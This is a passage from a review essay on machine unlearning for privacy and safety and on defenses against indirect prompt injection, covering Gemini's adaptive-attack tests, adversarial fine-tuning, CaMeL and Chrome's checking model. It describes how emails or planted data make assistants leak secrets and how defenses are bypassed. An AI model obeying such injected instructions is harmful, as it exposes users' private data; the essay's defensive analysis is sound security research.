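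A business must also act quickly on a deletion request. California's statute allows 45 days to reply, which the business can extend once by another 45, and regulations published by the state's privacy agency (CPPA, 2026) specify calendar days for the initial period. Bogen and colleagues mistakenly give the limit as 45 business days, extendable to 90. The regulations do count business days for a different duty, confirming receipt of the request within 10. The initial deadline is therefore a little over six weeks, not nine, which strengthens Bogen and colleagues' argument that retraining for each request is impractical.

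Suppression suits other privacy complaints better, such as the one about the inferred health condition, where there is no record to delete. Courts sometimes accept suppression. In 2019 the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain search results from users in EU countries, without necessarily requiring it to erase the underlying data. But a company that filters out a private fact may have to keep a copy of it for the filter to use, even though the person asked for the fact to be forgotten.

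Unlearning is difficult to use for safety mainly because dangerous knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge. A developer can delete the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, but a capable model could derive formulas for toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, and few people would want a model that knows no chemistry. Users can also paste the missing information into a prompt, after which the model can reason about it as if it had never been removed. Ilia Shumailov (one of the paper's authors) and his colleagues named this "ununlearning". The usual safety benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions called WMDP, does not test for it.

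Bogen and colleagues conclude that researchers should test each method against a particular legal regime, because a technique that satisfies a privacy regulator may be useless in a copyright case. They also want evaluations to cover the whole system, including its filters. A model with public parameters has no filters unless the people who run it add them. They ask judges and policymakers to accept reasonable best efforts. Under that standard, a company that removed the data and filtered related outputs would not face massive fines if something similar still appeared in an output.

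This last recommendation is sensible given what the methods can do, but it would also suit AI developers, and some of the paper's authors work for them. A standard of reasonable effort requires a way to tell real effort from token effort. The authors suggest measuring suppression by how hard it is to extract the information afterwards, but they offer no comparable measure for removal.

### Testing whether removal controls outputs

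The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, published in May 2024, stated that unlearning can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities, such as those useful for building weapons. Bogen and colleagues quote it as a notable example of the belief they dispute. But the report stated only that unlearning can "help", and later experiments give that weaker claim some support. Most of that support comes from filtering data before training, which amounts to retraining from scratch without the data.

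O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. They tested the models on WMDP's biology questions, which cover harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so the team discarded questions whose answers a model could guess without reading the question.

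The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The team found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the removed material, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Circuit breaking, a suppression method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working after further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

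So removing a whole topic can control what a model reveals about it, and can do so more durably than suppression. This weakens the interpretation that the paper shows removal does little for outputs. The paper's literal claim that removal guarantees nothing still holds, because the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped with this problem, but no combination of defenses withstood further training together with such a passage.

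O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can find such a passage with a search tool may not gain much from the model. That seems too optimistic, since a model can also explain a passage the reader doesn't understand, which is one of the cases that worried Bogen and colleagues. The experiment also differs greatly from a person's deletion request, which might cover a few pages whose contents appear elsewhere. It removed millions of documents about a technical subject that a fairly small model could not infer on its own.

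*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes data filtering as the preferred safeguard for biological models. The training data for one such model, Evo 2, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went a step further, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical documents out of the training text, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring each model level with an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers. For models with about one billion parameters, the results were:

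| Method | Medical text needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.10 |
| Filtering, then RMU (an unlearning method applied after training) | 0.15 |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 |

The new method made the attacker do twenty times as much training, and its advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model trained on, so the attack still takes little training. Filtering alone also looks much weaker here than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, probably because a model can quickly learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which makes it better at predicting them, whereas answering WMDP's questions takes specific facts. Claims about how long removal lasts therefore depend heavily on the test.

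DETER also shows why removal and suppression need separate names. It trains on the documents that the filter removed, so they still influence the parameters. That may be worthwhile for suppressing dangerous knowledge, but it would be a strange response to someone who asked a company to stop using her data.

Bogen and colleagues predicted that unlearning techniques were unlikely to improve significantly soon. The small gain from RMU suggests that this prediction has held up fairly well for finished models. The larger gains have come from decisions made before or during training, which don't help someone who complains about a model that already exists.

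### Regulators and legal scholars

In July 2025 the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum brought together technical experts and data protection regulators from around the world. Gray and Smith's summary of the meeting repeats four of the five mismatches almost unchanged and covers side effects separately. The experts agreed that developers did not yet routinely use exact or approximate unlearning, and that most relied on filters. They discussed saving up deletion requests for the next scheduled retraining, but doubted that companies would do it, partly because removing a lot of data at once could make the new model worse.

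Hutson and colleagues build on the paper, treating unlearning as a partial remedy to use alongside collecting less data, differential privacy and outside oversight. They also want the remedy to be proportionate to the harm, ranging from targeted unlearning to destroying a whole model. They argue that if a regulator reads the right to erasure literally, only structural removal or another method with a formal guarantee gives a defensible assurance that the data is gone. Given the experts' account of industry practice, this means that most developers in 2025 could not have given such a regulator that assurance.

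The law article also raises two problems that can follow a successful removal. Anyone with copies of a model from before and after a deletion may be able to compare them and work out whose data the company deleted, unless the method adds randomness to hide the change. And if the company has already used the model to train smaller ones, removing data from the original doesn't change them, so the company has to track them down as well.

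Neither source is fully independent of the paper. Two of its authors, A. Feder Cooper and Ken Ziyu Liu, were among the four academic researchers at the roundtable, and Hutson and colleagues thank three of the paper's authors for their support. The two sources' agreement with the paper shows that the argument has reached regulators and lawyers, but it adds little evidence that the argument is right. The argument also hasn't settled what the law requires. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, finds little consensus on how to apply the right to be forgotten to language models.

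## Defending assistants against instructions hidden in data: Gemini and CaMeL

Differential privacy and unlearning deal with what a model learned in training, but an assistant also reads new text while it works, and some of it comes from strangers. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, give the example of a user who regularly asks Gemini, Google's AI model, to summarize his unread emails. An attacker who knows this sends him an email containing instructions for the model. Gemini retrieves this email with the others, follows the instructions and forwards the user's private emails to the attacker.

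This is indirect prompt injection, and the attacker could also have used a web page or a file. Unlike data poisoning, it requires no access to the training data. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the retrieved text as a single stream and does not reliably tell them apart. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that there is no known reliable way to make a model obey one part of its input while safely processing another. Training a model to refuse offensive or dangerous requests doesn't solve the problem, because an injected instruction can be an ordinary request such as "send this email".

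### Testing Gemini with attacks that adapt

Shi and colleagues, a team of 14 at Google DeepMind, published their report in May 2025. They credit Terzis with leadership guidance and several rounds of comments on the manuscript.

The team invented thousands of conversations in which a user had revealed a passport number, a social security number or a password reset token. The user then asked Gemini to summarize an email or calendar invitation containing the attacker's message. An attack succeeded only if Gemini called a function that sent the correct secret to the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which an attack succeeds.

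Automated programs wrote the malicious messages and revised them according to how the model responded. The team then scored each message on conversations the programs had not used, so the message had to work without the attacker knowing the secret or the earlier conversation. This case worried the team most because an attacker could cheaply send one such message to many people. At least one of three attack methods succeeded more than 70% of the time in every setting against Gemini 2.0 with no defenses. Developing an effective message cost less than $10. The tests covered only the model, without the further protections in Google's products.

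The team then tried eight defenses on Gemini 2.0, using the calendar test with passport numbers. Four of them change the prompt, and the other four try to detect an attack. The team tested each with static attacks, which they had prepared in advance against the undefended model, and with adaptive attacks, which they adjusted to the particular defense. These are the success rates of the best attack method in each case:

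| Defense | Static attack (%) | Adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Changes to the prompt* | | |
| Explanation and examples of attacks | 67.6 | 98.4 |
| Markers throughout the retrieved text ("spotlighting") | 75.2 | 82.4 |
| Rewording of the retrieved text | 77.4 | 95.2 |
| Warning after the retrieved text | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| *Detection* | | |
| Filter for improbable strings of text | 99.8 | 75.0 |
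| Gemini checks for an attack itself | 44.2 | 66.2 |
| Separate model compares the response with the retrieved text | 68.2 | 14.8 |
| Separate model compares the response with the user's request | 0.4 | 3.0 |

Adaptive attacks matched or beat static ones in 16 of 24 comparisons, counting each attack method separately. Shi and colleagues suspect that where adaptive attacks did worse, the defense gave the attack program confusing feedback without making the model safer. A real attacker can use whichever message works, so the higher number in each row is the better guide. By that measure, six of the eight defenses let an attack through about two-thirds of the time or more. Static tests can be misleading. Against Spotlighting, two of the three static attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time, but all three adaptive versions succeeded more than 60%.

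The most effective defense uses a separate model to check whether Gemini's response makes sense given the user's request. That model never sees the retrieved text, so the attacker cannot give it instructions directly. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning and the detection methods probably fit this simple test too closely and may do worse against more complex attacks.

### Training Gemini 2.5 to ignore injected instructions

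The team also used adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples of attacks. They generated thousands of successful malicious messages, placed them in varied conversations, and paired each with a response that followed the user's request instead of the attacker's. To get these responses, they gave the model the warning and discarded any answer that the separate checking model flagged. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and added reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. The examples included the email function but not the calendar function, so the calendar test shows whether the protection carries over to an unfamiliar tool.

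On a static set of 1,799 prompts, the attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. Adaptive attacks succeeded much more often. The strongest method worked on Gemini 2.5 53.6% of the time in the email test and 94.6% in the calendar test, compared with 99.8% and 100% on Gemini 2.0. The success rate of a method that adds random-looking text fell from 98.6% to zero in the calendar test. The average across the three methods and two tests fell from 89% to 42%, but attackers can choose the strongest method.

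The 18% and the 94.6% are not directly comparable. The static set covered five tools and all three kinds of secret, while the calendar test covered one tool and one kind. The 94.6% is also the result for only the most effective message. Adaptation may therefore explain only part of the gap. Unfamiliar tools don't explain the gap, since the five tools in the static set were also missing from the training examples. Shi and colleagues write that without adaptive tests they would have thought Gemini 2.5 more robust than it is.

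Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt cut the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. Most of that improvement seems to come from the warning, because the same attack method succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning and no special training. However, the warning tells the model not to reveal private information, and users sometimes want an assistant to share it, for instance when booking a flight.

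The team reports no noticeable loss of general ability from the training, citing a public leaderboard on which Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models. This makes serious damage unlikely, but the leaderboard doesn't compare the model with a version trained without the attacks.

Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that their attacks tried to cause only one extra function call and that the tests mostly used text, not images or audio. The same attack methods produced both the training examples and the tests, so nobody knows how well the training protects against a new method. Developers cannot count on better models to solve the problem, because a model that follows instructions more faithfully is sometimes easier to attack. The team therefore recommends defense in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that the others still work if one fails.

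### How CaMeL separates plans from data

Willison argues that 99% is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the 1% of attacks that get through. CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", aims for a stronger guarantee by restricting what the system around the model can do. Terzis and nine co-authors introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Three of those co-authors, including Shi, also worked on the Gemini report.

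CaMeL builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023, which uses two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results only by name, so it can have a summary displayed without reading it.

This design has a flaw, which Willison says he learned of from the CaMeL paper. He explains CaMeL using a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. With only the two models, the privileged model plans to fetch the email, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the reminder there. Hidden instructions in the email can't add a step to this plan, but they can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The system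 then follows the plan and sends the reminder to the attacker. If the user had asked it to send a confidential document, the attacker would now have it.

CaMeL therefore tracks the data as well. The privileged model uses only the user's request to write its plan, which is a program in a restricted version of Python. As the program runs, CaMeL labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and anything derived from that value inherits the labels. The last email is untrusted, so the address taken from it is untrusted too. Before each action, a rule checks the action and the labels, then allows or denies the action, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. In Willison's example, the rules let the assistant read email freely but send it only to trusted recipients. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

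These rules apply even if the attacker completely fools the quarantined model, so the protection doesn't depend on recognizing a malicious message. But CaMeL controls actions and can't ensure that the content is true, so a malicious email could still distort a summary of the inbox. CaMeL can also do little when a user asks the assistant to follow a document's instructions. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, discuss a test in which the user asks the assistant to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. They note that CaMeL's threat model excludes this case.

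### What the protection costs

Somebody has to write and maintain CaMeL's rules. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, finds such rules hard to think through and is nervous about leaving them to ordinary users. Asking for approval too often is also risky, because tired users start to approve everything.

Strict rules also block some legitimate tasks. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, and tried each task three times. With the rules off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 attempts using one model and 34 using another. With the rules on, it completed 18 with each model. The loss is large, though the margin of error is wide with only 16 tasks, and the researchers were comparing CaMeL with their own system.

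With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, and with them off, it still blocked all but five of 622. The rules therefore added little security in this test, despite their large drawbacks. About two-thirds of the attacks needed an action that the user's task would normally never include, so separating the two models was usually enough to stop them. The rules may matter more in practice, since Shi and colleagues classify AgentDojo as a static benchmark, and an attacker who knew about CaMeL would probably focus on corrupting data within a legitimate plan.

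Planning in advance makes agents complete fewer tasks, even without any rules. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks shared among several agents. It lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures happened because the plan was set before the data was seen. An ordinary agent can add a step when it discovers it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can only follow paths already in its program. Better models seem to anticipate more of these cases, so the drop in completed tasks may continue to shrink.

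CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL took significantly longer than lightweight defenses because the model has to write a program instead of choosing a tool. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL checks its rules only as the plan runs, so it may do a lot of work before it reaches a forbidden step. They propose checking the whole plan before it starts. This would also allow rules about the whole task, such as a requirement to close every security incident before finishing.

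CaMeL's guarantee has gaps. Garby and colleagues found that its labels can miss information that leaks indirectly. Suppose a program starts with a public note that a customer is rich, changes the note if her balance is low, and sends an email if the note is unchanged. CaMeL marks the note as secret only if the program changes it, so when her balance is high, the note stays public and the email reveals that the balance is high. An attacker can't write the program, so this leak would normally require the privileged model to write unsafe code by mistake.

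Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, demonstrated a more practical problem with teams of agents, using a team in which every agent ran CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The coordinator got the data from one agent and included the summary in its instructions to another, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. Instructions planted in the database therefore reached a privileged model, and the applicants' details went to an outside email address.

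Their solution is to send instructions and data between agents separately. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the new method. The new method lowered the task completion rate on the industrial test by about another three percentage points.

### Combining the approaches in products

Adversarial fine-tuning lets an assistant change its plans as it reads and doesn't require users to maintain rules, but it can't guarantee that an attack will fail. CaMeL offers stronger protection but makes the assistant less flexible. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Willison discusses a paper that recommends sacrificing some flexibility for security and includes CaMeL's approach among six patterns for safer agents. The paper argues that general-purpose agents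 are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defenses depend on current language models. Willison calls this realistic, though he admits that limiting what agents can do is unpopular.

Shi and colleagues would train the model to recognize attacks and also surround it with a system like CaMeL, which limits the damage when the model fails. This seems sensible, because training could make the quarantined model less likely to return a false address or a distorted summary, which CaMeL alone does not prevent. But the combination they measured was adversarial fine-tuning with the warning, so the benefits of combining fine-tuning with CaMeL are still a prediction.

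Several layers of defense already protect Google's products. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists filters for malicious content, reminders to the model to ignore injected instructions, removal of suspicious links, and user confirmation for some risky actions. These defenses supplement the training of Gemini 2.5.

CaMeL has influenced Chrome's browsing agent more directly. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate model that approves or rejects each action the agent proposes, and says that CaMeL and Willison's design partly inspired it. This checking model sees only metadata about the action, so text on a malicious web page can't reach it directly. However, the planning model still reads untrusted pages, and the checking model makes a judgment instead of enforcing a fixed plan. The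 design is closer to the most effective defense in the Gemini tests than to CaMeL. Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for a task and is designed to pause before purchases and other sensitive actions. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, still described this approach in August 2026.

In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026), Gavish, of Google's security team, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". He reports that further training has made attacks on Gemini less successful, but gives no success rates.

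*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by outside researchers, reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the model's final answer. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 8.5% covers all attempts against that model, including weak ones, so it can't be compared with the 94.6% that Google measured for its most effective message against another version of Gemini 2.5.

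Newer Gemini models and products have also been vulnerable. In June 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* that attackers could take over Gemini through Android notifications. In *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, attacks compromised a preview of the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 41.9% of runs, compared with an average of 19.6% across the models tested.

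A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a model is secure. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 2.1% of the time against the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Flash Lite completed only 28% of its ordinary tasks, so it may often have been unable to carry out the attacker's instructions.
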